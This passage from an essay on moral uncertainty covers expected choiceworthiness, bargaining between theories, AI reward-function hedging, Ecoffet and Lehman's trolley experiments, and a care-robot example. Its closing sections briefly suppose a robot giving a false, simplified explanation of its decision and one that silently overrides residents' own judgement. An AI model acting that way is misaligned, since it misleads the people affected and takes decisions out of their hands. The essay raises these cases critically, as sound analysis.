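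Susan could be in the same position if she had a credence of 2% that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, and 1% in each of 98 different weights between a tenth and nine-tenths of human welfare. Splitting the drug is right on all 98 of those views, so she would be 98% sure that she should split it. Yet under My Favourite Theory she should give Anne everything. My Favourite Option at least gets this case right, since it favours splitting.

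Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, still thinks the objection fails. If it assumes that Tracy should do what is most likely to be right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which leads people to pay for a series of swaps that ends where it began. If it assumes that the versions of prioritarianism belong together, there must be a correct way to group theories, and followers of My Favourite Theory can use it. This is a fair answer to the charge that every way of counting theories is arbitrary, but it leaves Tracy without advice until someone identifies the correct grouping.

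Christian Tarsney proposes grouping theories that share a unit. People would then follow the group in which they had most credence and apply MEC within it. Both of Susan's views measure value in human welfare, so they would form a single group and she would split the drug. This version would rule out compromises only between theories that can't be compared. Tracy's problem would return if her versions of prioritarianism couldn't be compared with one another.

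### Coin tosses and repeated choices

One argument against refusing the compromise doesn't require Susan to compare her two views. If she has equal credence in them, My Favourite Theory gives her no reason to prefer either patient, so she might toss a coin. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25 if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, and 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 75 if it counts fully.

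| | Counts for nothing | Counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin for the whole vial | 25 | 75 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 |

Splitting is better on both views than a fair coin flip between the two extremes, even though each view ranks one of the extremes above splitting. Biasing the coin doesn't help much, because splitting is still better on both views than any lottery that gives Anne between a 4% and a 98% chance of getting the vial.

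The same thing happens without a coin if Susan treats two pairs of patients and follows a different view each time, giving the whole vial to the human in the first pair and to the chimpanzee in the second.

| | Counts for nothing | Counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| One extreme, then the other | 50 + 0 = 50 | 50 + 100 = 150 |
| Split both times | 49 + 49 = 98 | 98 + 98 = 196 |

It makes no difference whether one doctor or two make these choices. If two doctors lean slightly towards different views and both follow My Favourite Theory, together they achieve 50 and 150. Each would have reason, according to the view she favours, to sign an agreement that both will split.

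But these comparisons are no objection to always taking the same side. Giving everything to the human patient twice is worth 100 on both views. That beats splitting twice by 2 if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, but loses by 96 if it counts fully. Gustafsson and Torpman's condition for ties keeps Susan on one side while her credences stay equal. Their rule still has her act as if she were at least 98% sure of a view she gives only 50% credence, but no other plan is better on both views.

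### The general result

A theorem connects these comparisons with MEC. Suppose there are finitely many options and theories, and each theory's numbers can be averaged over chances. Then an option has the highest expected choiceworthiness, or ties for the highest, under at least one set of credences exactly when no lottery over the options is better than it on every theory. The economist David Pearce proved an equivalent result about games in 1984, while working out which strategies a rational player could choose. The result is closely related to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s.

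One direction is easy to prove. If some lottery is better than an option on every theory, its credence-weighted average is also higher, whatever the credences. At least one option in the lottery must score at least as high as that average, so the original option can't be the best.

The other direction is easiest to see on a graph. With two theories, each option is a point whose horizontal position is its value on the first theory and whose vertical position is its value on the second. The lotteries fill in the shape whose corners are the outermost points. If nothing in this shape is both above and to the right of an option, it is on the shape's upper-right edge. One can then draw a straight line through it with the whole shape on or below the line. The slope of the line gives a pair of credences for which no option has a higher expected choiceworthiness than this one.

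Susan's split passes this test. It would fail if half the vial raised Anne's welfare only to 25, so that splitting scored 25 and 74. A lottery with a 51% chance of giving Anne everything and a 49% chance of giving Charlotte everything would score 25.5 and 74.5, both higher, so no credences could make that split the best option under MEC.

The test doesn't require a common unit, because it compares the lottery with the compromise on one theory at a time. Multiplying all of a theory's numbers by 100 would change which credences favoured the compromise, but not whether any did. If a compromise fails the test, supporters of MEC can therefore reject it even when they can't agree on how to compare the two theories.

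Passing the test isn't enough to justify the compromise, because both of Susan's extreme options pass it too. Each is best if she is sure enough of one view. The theorem shows that someone who always favours Anne acts as if they had different credences. Showing that this is a mistake also requires the claim that their choices should fit their actual credences.

### When credences change

People who follow their favourite moral theory start acting on a different one when their favourite changes. Gustafsson uses this to argue against the rule of following one's favourite theory, which he had earlier defended with Torpman.

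His argument applies easily to Susan. Suppose she has equal credence in her two views and is about to read a new argument about the moral status of chimpanzees. She doesn't know which view it will support, but she knows it will raise her credence in that view to 60%. Under My Favourite Theory, she will give the whole vial to whichever patient the argument favours.

As far as Susan can tell before reading the article, there is a 60% chance that its argument will support whichever view is true. If chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, her plan therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0 = 30. If it counts fully, the plan is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80. Splitting the drug whatever she reads is worth 49 in the first case and 98 in the second. So she can already know that splitting is better on both views than following her favourite theory. The condition about ties doesn't help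 her, because there will be no tie when she has to choose.

Gustafsson's own case has only two options at a time. You begin with equal credence in two theories, and new evidence will raise your credence in one of them by some ε less than 1/4. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a bold one, worth 5 on the theory the evidence favoured and 1 on the other.

Under My Favourite Theory you will always choose the bold option, because it is better by 1 on your new favourite. On either theory, the expected value of this plan is

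(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

Always choosing the safe option is worth 4. Since ε is less than 1/4, the safe plan is better on both theories. For example, if the evidence will raise your credence to 60%, the bold plan is worth 3.4.

The value of the bold option depends, a little oddly, on which theory the evidence supports. Gustafsson removes this feature in a second case, where a random event independent of the evidence determines which theory the bold option will suit. The bold option is worth 7 on the theory it suits and 1 on the other, and the safe option is worth 6 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, you choose the bold option only when it suits your favourite. That plan has an expected value of 5 + 3ε on each theory, compared with 6 for always playing safe, so it is worse on both whenever ε is less than 1/3.

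My Favourite Option and the Borda rule give the same result in both cases. So does variance normalization, even though it favours the split in Susan's case. When there are only two options, equalizing the variance makes the gap between them the same size on every theory, so the method always picks the option that the more probable theory ranks higher. Ted Lockhart's method, which equalizes the distance between the best and worst available options, fails for the same reason.

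Gustafsson thinks the problem will affect any rule that avoids comparisons between theories. Without them, all one can say about the choice between the bold and safe options is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more probable. It is then hard to see what one could do except follow the more probable theory.

A defender of My Favourite Theory could adopt a plan at the beginning and stick to it. No theory ranks the bold plan first at that point, so the rule wouldn't permit that plan. Gustafsson replies that sticking to the initial plan would mean ignoring moral evidence one has since received, and that there is no reason to give one's earlier credences such authority. Planning ahead therefore works only if the person carries out the plan even after she has stopped believing that it is best.

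MEC avoids the problem as long as the exchange rate between theories stays fixed. Gustafsson is sceptical about these exchange rates. He argues that even if there were a universal scale of moral value, two versions of utilitarianism could differ only in how much is at stake according to each, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism would give us no reason to believe one over the other. He still concludes that MEC may be the best approach available, because even an arbitrary exchange rate keeps a person's choices coherent. The only alternative he leaves open is that any uncertainty about morality is irrational.

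Susan's exchange rate isn't arbitrary, and she should split the drug even if the rate is wrong by a factor of 10. Gustafsson's worry is more serious for compromises between theories that have less in common.

### Hedging between attitudes to risk

In *Against Moral Hedging* (2015), Ittay Nissan-Rozen argues that people who hedge between moral theories can violate a plausible dominance principle when the theories disagree about risk. The principle is that if you would prefer one option to another however the facts turned out, you should prefer it before you know the facts.

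An example with invented numbers shows how the conflict arises. Someone has equal credence in two theories, one that judges a gamble by its average outcome and one that judges it by its worst outcome. She can choose a safe option worth 4 on both theories or a gamble on a coin flip.

| | Heads | Tails | Value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble, on the first theory | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble, on the second theory | 0 | 10 | 0 |
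| Average for the gamble | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Safe option | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If she knew how the coin would land, whether heads or tails, the gamble would have an expected choiceworthiness of 5 and she should take it. But before the toss its expected choiceworthiness is only 2.5, because the second theory gives so much weight to the worst outcome. Under MEC she should play safe, although she knows she would prefer the gamble once she saw the coin.

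MacAskill and colleagues reply that anyone who is unsure how averse to risk she ought to be shouldn't find this dominance principle plausible. Their reply is convincing in this example because neither theory ranks the gamble higher both when the coin lands heads and when it lands tails. Only the average of the two theories does, and the average isn't a theory she believes. In Gustafsson's cases, by contrast, the safe plan is better according to both theories.

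She could still lose money. If she were allowed to switch after the toss for a small fee, she would pay it whichever way the coin landed and end up with the gamble she had turned down, minus the fee. Nissan-Rozen's argument is therefore a reason to be careful about applying MEC to theories that disagree about risk. It doesn't affect Susan, who knows what the drug will do and is certain that welfare should be added up.

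### Proportional splitting

Another way to refuse MEC is to divide one's resources instead of looking for a single best option. Under this rule, which Kaczmarek and colleagues call Proportionality, someone with a credence of x% in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends. If a donor is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for children abroad and one that favours local soup kitchens, they think she should give to both in proportion to her credences. They note that philanthropists have distributed billions of dollars in roughly this way.

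MEC rarely supports this. Suppose the donor has a credence of 60% in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good when spent on deworming, and 40% in one on which it does five times as much good when spent on soup kitchens. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the choiceworthiness of her donations is 100 + 4d on the first theory and 500 − 4d on the second. The expected choiceworthiness is

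0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Expected choiceworthiness increases with d, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming. Proportional splitting would score 340 on the first theory and 260 on the second, out of a possible 500 on each.

Kaczmarek and colleagues observe that when a person knows all the relevant facts, Proportionality never puts resources towards something that every theory rejects, because each share goes to a use that some theory recommends. In this sense it rules out compromises such as the bed nets in Procreation and leaving both shafts open in Mining Safari.

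But the shares can add up to something that is wrong on every theory. The donor's division of her money falls 160 short of the best on one theory and 240 short on the other. Susan's vial is a more favourable example. She would assign half the drug to each of her two views, since she has equal credence in them. On the view that chimpanzees don't matter, its half should go to Anne. On the other view, its half should go to Charlotte, since that raises her welfare from 0 to 49, while a second half would raise Anne's only from 49 to 50. Susan would therefore split the drug, which is wrong on both views.

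Proportionality therefore gets Susan's case right, but only because giving each patient half happens to work well. It doesn't account for how the shares combine, so it gives a bad result in Procreation, where they cancel out.

### Bargaining between theories

Kaczmarek and colleagues try to fix this problem by letting imaginary representatives of the theories trade. In their Moral Marketplace Theory, each theory has one representative, who owns a share of the resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares separately or sign a contract to do something else. They sign only if each of them prefers the contract to what would otherwise happen.

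What happens without a contract is called the disagreement point. For money, it is the proportional split. For a choice between fixed options, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each representative's chance of deciding equals one's credence in the theory. If several contracts would benefit everyone, the representatives choose by a method that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. With two theories, they choose the option A with the highest value of

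(CW₁(A) − CW₁(d)) × (CW₂(A) − CW₂(d))

where d is the disagreement point. Each bracket is how much one theory gains from the deal. Multiplying the gains favours deals that benefit both sides. Gains of 4 and 4 give a product of 16, for instance, while gains of 2 and 6 give only 12.

If Susan has equal credence in her two views and can divide the vial only by choosing the split, the disagreement point is the coin toss, which is worth 25 on one view and 75 on the other.

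| | Gain if chimpanzees count for nothing | Gain if they count fully |
|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 − 25 = 25 | 50 − 75 = −25 |
| Split | 49 − 25 = 24 | 98 − 75 = 23 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 − 25 = −25 | 100 − 75 = 25 |

Splitting the drug is the only option that both representatives prefer to the lottery, and the product of their gains over the lottery is 24 × 23 = 552, so they agree to split it. If p is Susan's credence that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing, the lottery is worth 50p on that view and 100 − 50p on the other. Both representatives prefer splitting to the lottery whenever p is between 4% and 98%, which is almost exactly the range in which MEC favours splitting.

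The two methods reach this agreement in different ways. If every number on the second view were multiplied by 100, then under MEC at equal credence Susan should give Charlotte everything. The bargain would stay the same, because the product for every possible deal would also be multiplied by 100. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider this a major advantage, since the representatives never have to compare their theories' units. Bargaining can also favour a compromise that MEC rejects. On the published figures for Mining Safari, the representatives leave both shafts open, while under MEC the rescuer should block the canaries' shaft.

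Bargaining also avoids some of MEC's least attractive implications. Under MEC, a small doubt could stop the father in Harman's example from teaching his daughter to drive. In bargaining, the representatives of his two theories have nothing to trade, so they reach no agreement. In one version of the bargaining theory, he should then do whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, which is to teach her.

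In another version, the decision-maker should actually hold the lottery. In the trolley case, this would mean a 10% chance of pushing George to his death, even though the decision-maker is 90% confident that doing so would violate George's rights. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about this version, which one of them finds plausible and another finds wildly unattractive.

Ignoring stakes also has a drawback. When no trade is possible, the first version follows the more probable theory even if, by any reasonable comparison, far more is at stake according to the other. This protects the father from a far-fetched worry, but it would also let someone who is 51% confident that a trivial pleasure is permissible ignore a 49% chance that it is an atrocity. Someone who thinks moral theories can be compared at least roughly will see this as throwing away information.

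The result also depends on which decisions the representatives discuss together. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to helping homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. According to the first, killing one person is slightly better than letting two die, and reducing extinction risk is much better than helping the homeless. According to the second, letting two die is much better than killing one, and helping the homeless is slightly better than reducing extinction risk.

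Suppose each theory scores 10 points if the choice it cares about more goes its way and 1 point if the other does. If the representatives treat the choices separately, they have nothing to trade, and two lotteries give each theory an average of 5.5 points. If they discuss both together, they can agree to let the two die and reduce extinction risk, which gives each theory 10. This package is also a unanimously rejected compromise, because each theory would score 11 if both choices went its way, though the other would then score 0.

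Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the representatives should bargain over every plan the person can decide on now. Jenny can decide on both matters at once, so she should choose the package. Nobody can decide today on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the rule doesn't require impossibly large negotiations. Under MEC, Jenny would reach the same package by considering the choices one at a time, if the two theories' points were comparable.

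Gustafsson's case of the bold and safe options shows why bargaining over plans isn't always enough. Suppose the evidence will raise one's credence in one theory to 60%. Beforehand, each representative would like to choose the bold option only when it suits its own theory. A lottery between these two plans is worth 3.7 on each theory, so both representatives would agree to the safe option, which is worth 4. But once the evidence arrives, the representative of the favoured theory has a 60% chance of winning a new lottery and would gain by taking the bold option. If the agreement lapses, no new one will replace it, because each of the two options is worse than the lottery for one side. A person who bargains afresh therefore ends up with the bold plan, which beforehand was worse than the safe one on both theories. To avoid this by keeping the old agreement, she has to act on credences she no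 longer has.

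## AI systems that hedge between value systems

An AI system can reach a compromise like Susan's without anyone intending it to. Designers often specify an AI system's goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action the system might take. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, receives these numbers as rewards and learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. Designers who are unsure what the system should value can write several reward functions and give each a probability. If the system then maximizes its expected reward, it follows MEC with reward functions in place of moral theories.

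Suppose a robot in a care home has to choose how to watch over an elderly woman at night. Its designers have written one reward function that counts only her safety and another that counts only her privacy, and they think the two are equally likely to be right. A camera would show a fall immediately. Floor sensors would detect it slightly later but reveal only where she was walking. The robot could also leave her unmonitored.

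| | Only safety counts (50%) | Only privacy counts (50%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Floor sensors | 92 | 95 | 93.5 |
| No monitoring | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Neither reward function ranks the floor sensors first, but they have by far the highest expected reward. They remain the best choice as long as the probability that only safety counts is between about 5% and 92%.

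The designers can produce this behaviour by having the robot keep the two functions separate and average them whenever it makes a choice, or by averaging the functions beforehand and training the robot on the result. Both robots choose the sensors. But the second robot has only the averaged reward function, which ranks the sensors highest, and it has no record that each original function ranked another option higher. Its designers have in effect given it the averaged theory that Susan had no reason to believe.

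The difference matters if the robot can ask which function is right. With a reliable answer, the first robot could score 100 instead of 93.5, so it should ask if asking lowers its score by less than 6.5. The second robot gains nothing from asking, because no answer changes its rewards.

### Experiments with trolley problems

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents to act on more than one moral theory. The agents moved around small grids where a runaway trolley was heading for a group of people. In one version, an agent could do nothing, divert the trolley towards two other people, or push a large man onto the track to stop it. Under the utilitarian theory, everyone who was harmed counted. Under the deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, only people the agent itself harmed counted, and pushing the man was much worse than diverting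 the trolley. The number of people on the main track, X, varied from 1 to 10.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Diverting the trolley isn't the best option under either theory. When X is 10, it scores 1 point below the best option under each, while pushing the man scores 4 points below under deontology and doing nothing scores 9 points below under utilitarianism. By these numbers, diverting is a unanimously rejected compromise, but the 1-point loss under utilitarianism represents an additional person harmed, which few people would consider a small loss.

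Ecoffet and Lehman didn't run MEC on this problem, but the table shows what an agent using MEC would do if the two theories shared a unit. With ten people on the main track, the agent would divert the trolley when its credence in utilitarianism is between 11% and 75%. With three people, the range shrinks to 50% to 75%.

They did run MEC on a simpler problem, in which the agent could only divert the trolley towards one person or do nothing. They tried two versions of deontology that had the same preferences but scored diverting the trolley at −1 and −10 respectively. This strongly affected what the agent did. With five people on the main track, MEC favours diverting the trolley if the agent's credence in utilitarianism is above 20% with the first version, but above 71% with the second. The same change can stop MEC from choosing the compromise in the problem with three options. If X is 10,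 the credences are equal and all the deontological scores are multiplied by ten, doing nothing scores −5 and diverting the trolley scores −6.

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore concentrated on two rules that don't need a common unit. Variance voting extends variance normalization to agents that make a series of choices. In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory and has a budget of votes to use for or against each action. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The networks compete and make no deals, so Nash voting differs from the bargaining method of the Moral Marketplace Theory, despite its name.

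| Rule | Does the agent divert the trolley? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | Yes, at intermediate credences | Calculation |
| Variance voting | Yes, when the credences are fairly similar | Experiment |
| Nash voting | No, apart from minor artefacts | Experiment |
| Nash voting, trained against an unknown opponent | Occasionally | Experiment |
| Following one theory chosen at random | Never | Argument |

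Under Nash voting, a network whose theory has slightly more credence can put its whole voting budget on its preferred action and win, so it doesn't have to compromise. The agents reached compromises only when each network had trained without knowing which theory its opponent represented, which made tactical voting harder.

An agent that picks a theory at random, with chances equal to its credences, never compromises, but it becomes dangerous if it picks again at every step. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine an agent with 99.9% of its credence in theories that condemn some disastrous action and 0.1% in a theory that favours it. Over 1,000 steps, the agent has a 63% chance of taking the action at least once.

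The experiments also produced a compromise that was bad on both theories. In another version, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the man. The lie didn't matter under utilitarianism and was mildly wrong under deontology, so lying made sense only if the agent then pushed him. But agents trained with Q-learning, a standard method, often lied and then left the man alone. The method estimated the value of lying on each theory as if that theory would also control the next step. This overstated the utilitarian value of lying, because the utilitarian side then lost the vote on pushing. The mistake almost disappeared when Ecoffet and Lehman estimated values from what the agent would actually do next. A person who hedges one step at a time could make the same mistake.

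Variance voting had its own weakness. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, agents often switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, even though they never chose doomsday. A similar small change also affected Susan's choice under variance normalization, but the problem is worse for robots, because a household robot is always physically able to do countless terrible things and its designers have to decide which to include in the calculation.

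These results show that the rules behave roughly as their formulas imply, even over several steps. They are weak evidence about more realistic settings. Ecoffet and Lehman wrote the scores by hand, used a single training run for each variant, and chose representative plots by their own judgement when training was unstable. The experiments also can't show that diverting the trolley is right.

### Choosing a rule for a language model

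The agents in the grids couldn't choose their own decision rule. A language model can, if its developers describe several rules in a prompt and let it select one. *MET* (2026), which deals with moral reasoning in several languages, includes such a prompt. It presents a situation and lists ways of handling moral uncertainty for the model to choose from: commit to the most defensible framework, compare several frameworks without using a single measure, choose the most probable answer, maximize expected value, or choose the least harmful outcome.

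For the care robot, these rules lead to different actions. Maximizing expected value and avoiding the worst outcome both favour the floor sensors. Committing to one framework or choosing the most probable answer leads to the camera or to no monitoring. Comparing frameworks without a common measure may not determine a choice. A model that chooses a rule for each situation could therefore compromise in one home and take an extreme option in a very similar one, and the residents would have trouble predicting which. This conclusion is based on what the prompt allows, not on an experiment.

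Designers can also prevent compromises by ranking the theories, which the planning system described in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) allows. In the paper's running example, stealing insulin is best on a utilitarian theory and waiting is best on an absolutist one. If the designers rank one theory above the other, any improvement on the higher theory outweighs everything on the lower one. A care robot that ranked safety first would install the camera even if the sensors were only a thousandth of a point less safe. Compromises can arise only between theories with the same rank, and for those the system compares plans through arguments about how they might turn out.

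### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document describing the values it wants them to have. In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) do not assume any particular account of ethics. They want Claude to recognize that moral knowledge is still developing and that it can try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". Metaethical positions are views about what moral claims are and whether they can be true. In its summary of the document, Anthropic says it wants Claude to show skill and judgement in real decisions, including those involving moral uncertainty and disagreement.

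Calibration is a standard for beliefs. If Claude is calibrated, about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. But Susan could be perfectly calibrated whether she maximises expected choiceworthiness or follows My Favourite Theory, so asking for calibrated uncertainty doesn't settle whether to choose a compromise that every view rejects. The emphasis on judgement allows such a compromise without requiring Claude to calculate expected choiceworthiness.

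OpenAI puts more weight on who gives the instructions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that OpenAI doesn't want to adjudicate morality at a very broad level, and that its models instead follow a chain of command. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

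A chain of command works more like the planner's ranking than like MEC. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, however much the other seems to matter. Hedging is an option mainly when the instructions have equal authority or don't cover the case.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that, under the Spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover every interpretation if it can, and seek clarification or offer safer alternatives when needed. This differs from choosing a compromise that fits none of the interpretations. If someone asks for a list of countries "in order", a model can give one list in alphabetical order and another by population. A single list ordered partly alphabetically and partly by population would satisfy neither reading.

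Mowshowitz also quotes a passage more relevant to the care robot, in which OpenAI warns that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. A robot that silently weighed the woman's safety against her privacy and turned on the sensors could be doing this. If it explained the three options and suggested the sensors, it would be helping her decide. The passage therefore counts against hedging in secret, but not against the compromise itself.

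Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Any example in which all five values support the same response would have this problem. To learn whether to accept an option that is second best on every value, a model would need examples in which the values support different responses and a compromise is available.

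### When the people affected disagree

An AI system may also have to serve people who disagree with one another but have no doubts about their own views. Suppose the woman in the care home is certain that privacy matters most, and her daughter is certain that safety does. The robot turns on the floor sensors. The daughter objects that a camera would detect a fall sooner, and her mother objects to being tracked.

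Susan had a reason to accept her compromise because she was in doubt and preferred a small loss to the risk of a large one. Neither the woman nor her daughter is in doubt, so they don't have that reason to accept the sensors. The robot could tell each of them that the sensors are better by her own standards than a coin toss between the camera and no monitoring. But that is an argument from fairness, and it assumes that both have an equal claim to decide, which the woman could dispute because it is her bedroom.

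*Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* (Robinson 2023) explains why it is hard to decide how an AI system should handle moral disagreement. If Alice thinks a cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed, a system that advises them should treat their opinions as evidence. If Carla wants to ski on holiday and Dan wants to snorkel, there is no fact about which is better, and the system should look for a fair compromise. Moral disagreement could call for either approach. People who disagree about morality are disagreeing about what is true, at least if there are moral facts, but they may also have a claim to a fair say in decisions that affect them.

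Robinson divides the proposed methods into three kinds:

- Moral solutions apply a moral theory or principle and largely ignore who believes what. The principle might be one that everyone already accepts, such as a human right, or one that people would accept if they didn't know their own position in society.
- Compromise solutions combine people's moral judgements into a decision, for example by voting. Some researchers have proposed this for matching kidney donors with patients.
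- Epistemic solutions treat people's judgements as evidence about the moral truth. A system might use them to set its credences and then follow MEC. Robinson puts Ecoffet and Lehman's proposal in this group.

She considers moral solutions the weakest of the three kinds, because choosing one contested theory is risky and people often can't find a principle they all accept. She doesn't think either of the other two is clearly better than the other.

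Epistemic and compromise solutions can easily look the same. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that designers could base an agent's credences on their own beliefs or on a survey of the people affected. *Accounting for Context* (2026), which studies how an agent's circumstances should shape its moral credences, describes a low-credence theory as also one that few people in a society advocate. But the share of people who hold a view isn't the probability that it is true.

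Suppose ten residents share a lounge. Nine think only safety counts and one thinks only privacy does. If the robot uses these proportions as its credences, the expected reward is 90 for the camera, 92.3 for the floor sensors and 10 for leaving the lounge unmonitored. It therefore installs the sensors, and all ten residents object. In a vote between the sensors and the camera, the camera would win by nine votes to one.

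The robot would probably choose differently if it treated the ten opinions as evidence. Suppose it starts with equal credence in the two views and thinks each resident has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. One of the nine votes for safety cancels the one vote for privacy, and each of the other eight multiplies the odds that only safety counts by 1.5. The robot's credence in that view should then be about 96%, which is high enough to favour the camera. But if the nine residents all took their opinion from the same television programme, they might provide no more evidence than one person. Their votes would then only cancel the vote for privacy, so the robot's credence would stay at 50% and it should install the sensors.

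A defender of the sensors might say that the nine residents lose only 8 points each while the tenth gains 95, a net gain of 23. This argument treats the scores as benefits to the people who hold each view. That makes sense for Carla and Dan, who each get more or less of the holiday they want. It makes less sense for a moral view. Someone who thinks safety is what matters is worried about everyone in the lounge, and loses nothing merely because the robot acts on another view.

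Protecting the tenth resident from an outcome she finds intolerable still has some value. Participants in the study by Moore and colleagues preferred divisions of benefits that left no group far behind, so many people might call the sensors a good compromise. But judging a compromise between other people is different from accepting one that overrides your own moral view.

Robinson's example of a seatbelt law has the same difficulty. Some people think the law is morally required because it would save lives, and others find it repugnant because it restricts freedom. An AI system that combined their judgements might impose only a small fine on anyone who didn't wear a seatbelt. The first group could say that a small fine would save too few lives, and the second that the government shouldn't fine anyone for this at all.

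People can also disagree about how to handle their disagreement. The system could hold another vote, or treat people's opinions as evidence about which method is right, but people could disagree about that choice too. Robinson concludes that the designers have to pick some starting point, and that they should choose the design with the least moral risk, which depends on both the chance of getting something morally wrong and how much would be lost.

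Someone who favours voting could reply that this standard already sides with the epistemic approach because, like MEC, it weighs moral errors by their probability and size. If people are entitled to a say in decisions about their lives, designers shouldn't take it away just because they expect better results from another method. Robinson could answer that ignoring this entitlement would be a moral error, and that designers should count it as a risk. Her standard can then recommend voting, but only if designers give the entitlement enough weight.

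A system's behavior may not show whether it reflects one agent's doubt or other people's disagreement, just as Susan makes the same choice as a doctor who is sure that chimpanzee welfare counts half as much as human welfare. A care robot might choose the sensors because it is unsure what matters, because it is trying to be fair to people who disagree, or because its designers think safety and privacy both count. A resident who wants to challenge its decision needs to know which reason applies, since evidence about the moral truth would be relevant to the first but might not be to the second.

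### Numbers chosen by designers

Susan was responsible for her own credences. An AI system, however, may get its credences, its reward functions and the exchange rate between those functions from people who will never meet anyone affected by its decisions. Their choices can change what the system does, as in the trolley experiments, where multiplying one theory's scores by ten changed the agent's behavior under MEC.

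The compromise in the care home is fairly robust to such errors. With equal credence in the two reward functions, the floor sensors remain the best option even if the privacy scores are up to 18 times larger or about 12 times smaller. But the result also depends on which reward functions the designers include. Suppose they add a third that assigns −10,000 to any electronic monitoring and 0 to leaving the woman alone. If they give it a probability of 1% and divide the rest equally between the other two, the expected reward of the sensors falls from 93.5 to about −7, and the robot leaves her unmonitored.

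*Accounting for Context* calls an outcome fanatical when a theory with low credence has an outsized effect. Its formal framework gives every theory on the list a credence above 0, so a theory with large enough numbers can always dominate a weighted average. Harman's father faced this problem after listening to one speaker. A chatbot that adjusted its credences during conversations could meet many such speakers, including some who invented extreme theories to manipulate it. Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments couldn't test this danger, because their agents didn't revise their own credences.

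The way designers count theories can decide the outcome, as it can under My Favourite Theory. Ecoffet and Lehman describe a voting method in which each theory has a budget proportional to its credence, and the strength of its vote is the square root of what it spends. With 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology, diverting the trolley wins by about 0.77 to 0.63. If the designers split deontology into two versions that agree about the case, with 20% credence each, doing nothing wins by about 0.89 to 0.77. To avoid this problem, Ecoffet and Lehman scale the votes by credence instead of the budgets.

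One argument for hedging is that designers who refuse to hedge still have to make these choices. If they give the robot only the safety function, they act as if they were certain of it, and if they are wrong, the robot will put a camera in the bedroom of everyone it looks after. If they instead give it two functions and a probability for each, other people can at least see the assumptions and argue about them. Ecoffet and Lehman also trained their agents across a wide range of credences, so that designers could later change the credences without retraining the agents.

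### Many decisions at once

Susan treats two patients, but the designers of a care robot might sell 100,000 units. If only safety counts, the floor sensors lose 8 points in every home. Because the same moral view is correct in every home, these losses don't cancel out. They might if each robot were making a separate guess about an uncertain fact.

Repetition doesn't change what MEC recommends, since it multiplies every expected reward by the same number. But it makes the extreme options more alarming, because if every robot used a camera, there would be an even chance of getting the decision completely wrong in all 100,000 homes. Someone who especially wanted to avoid such large-scale disasters would have a stronger reason to choose the sensors than Susan had to split the drug.

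But repetition also makes it less reasonable to settle for the compromise permanently. Knowing which reward function was right would be worth 6.5 points in each home, or 650,000 in total, and the designers would have to find out only once. That is as valuable as replacing the worst option with the best one in 6,500 homes. A company that makes the same choice 100,000 times can spend far longer on moral philosophy than a doctor with two dying patients can. If it installed the sensors and stopped thinking about the question, it would be using the compromise as an excuse not to answer it.

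### Explaining an action that no stated value recommends

Suppose the daughter asks the robot why it didn't use the camera. An honest robot would have to say that it wasn't sure how much privacy mattered, and that it gave up a little safety to avoid a serious wrong. It couldn't say that the sensors were the safest option or the most private one, because neither is true.

A person can understand this explanation, so hedging doesn't have to be mysterious. But the system may give a simpler, false explanation, especially if the designers averaged the reward functions before training, because the robot then has no record of the disagreement. The honesty standards in Claude's constitution, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, include being transparent and non-deceptive. A model that followed them could still choose the compromise, but it couldn't claim that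 the sensors were best for safety. Robinson thinks many people would rightly be uneasy about a system that looked only for decisions and rationalizations they were likely to accept.

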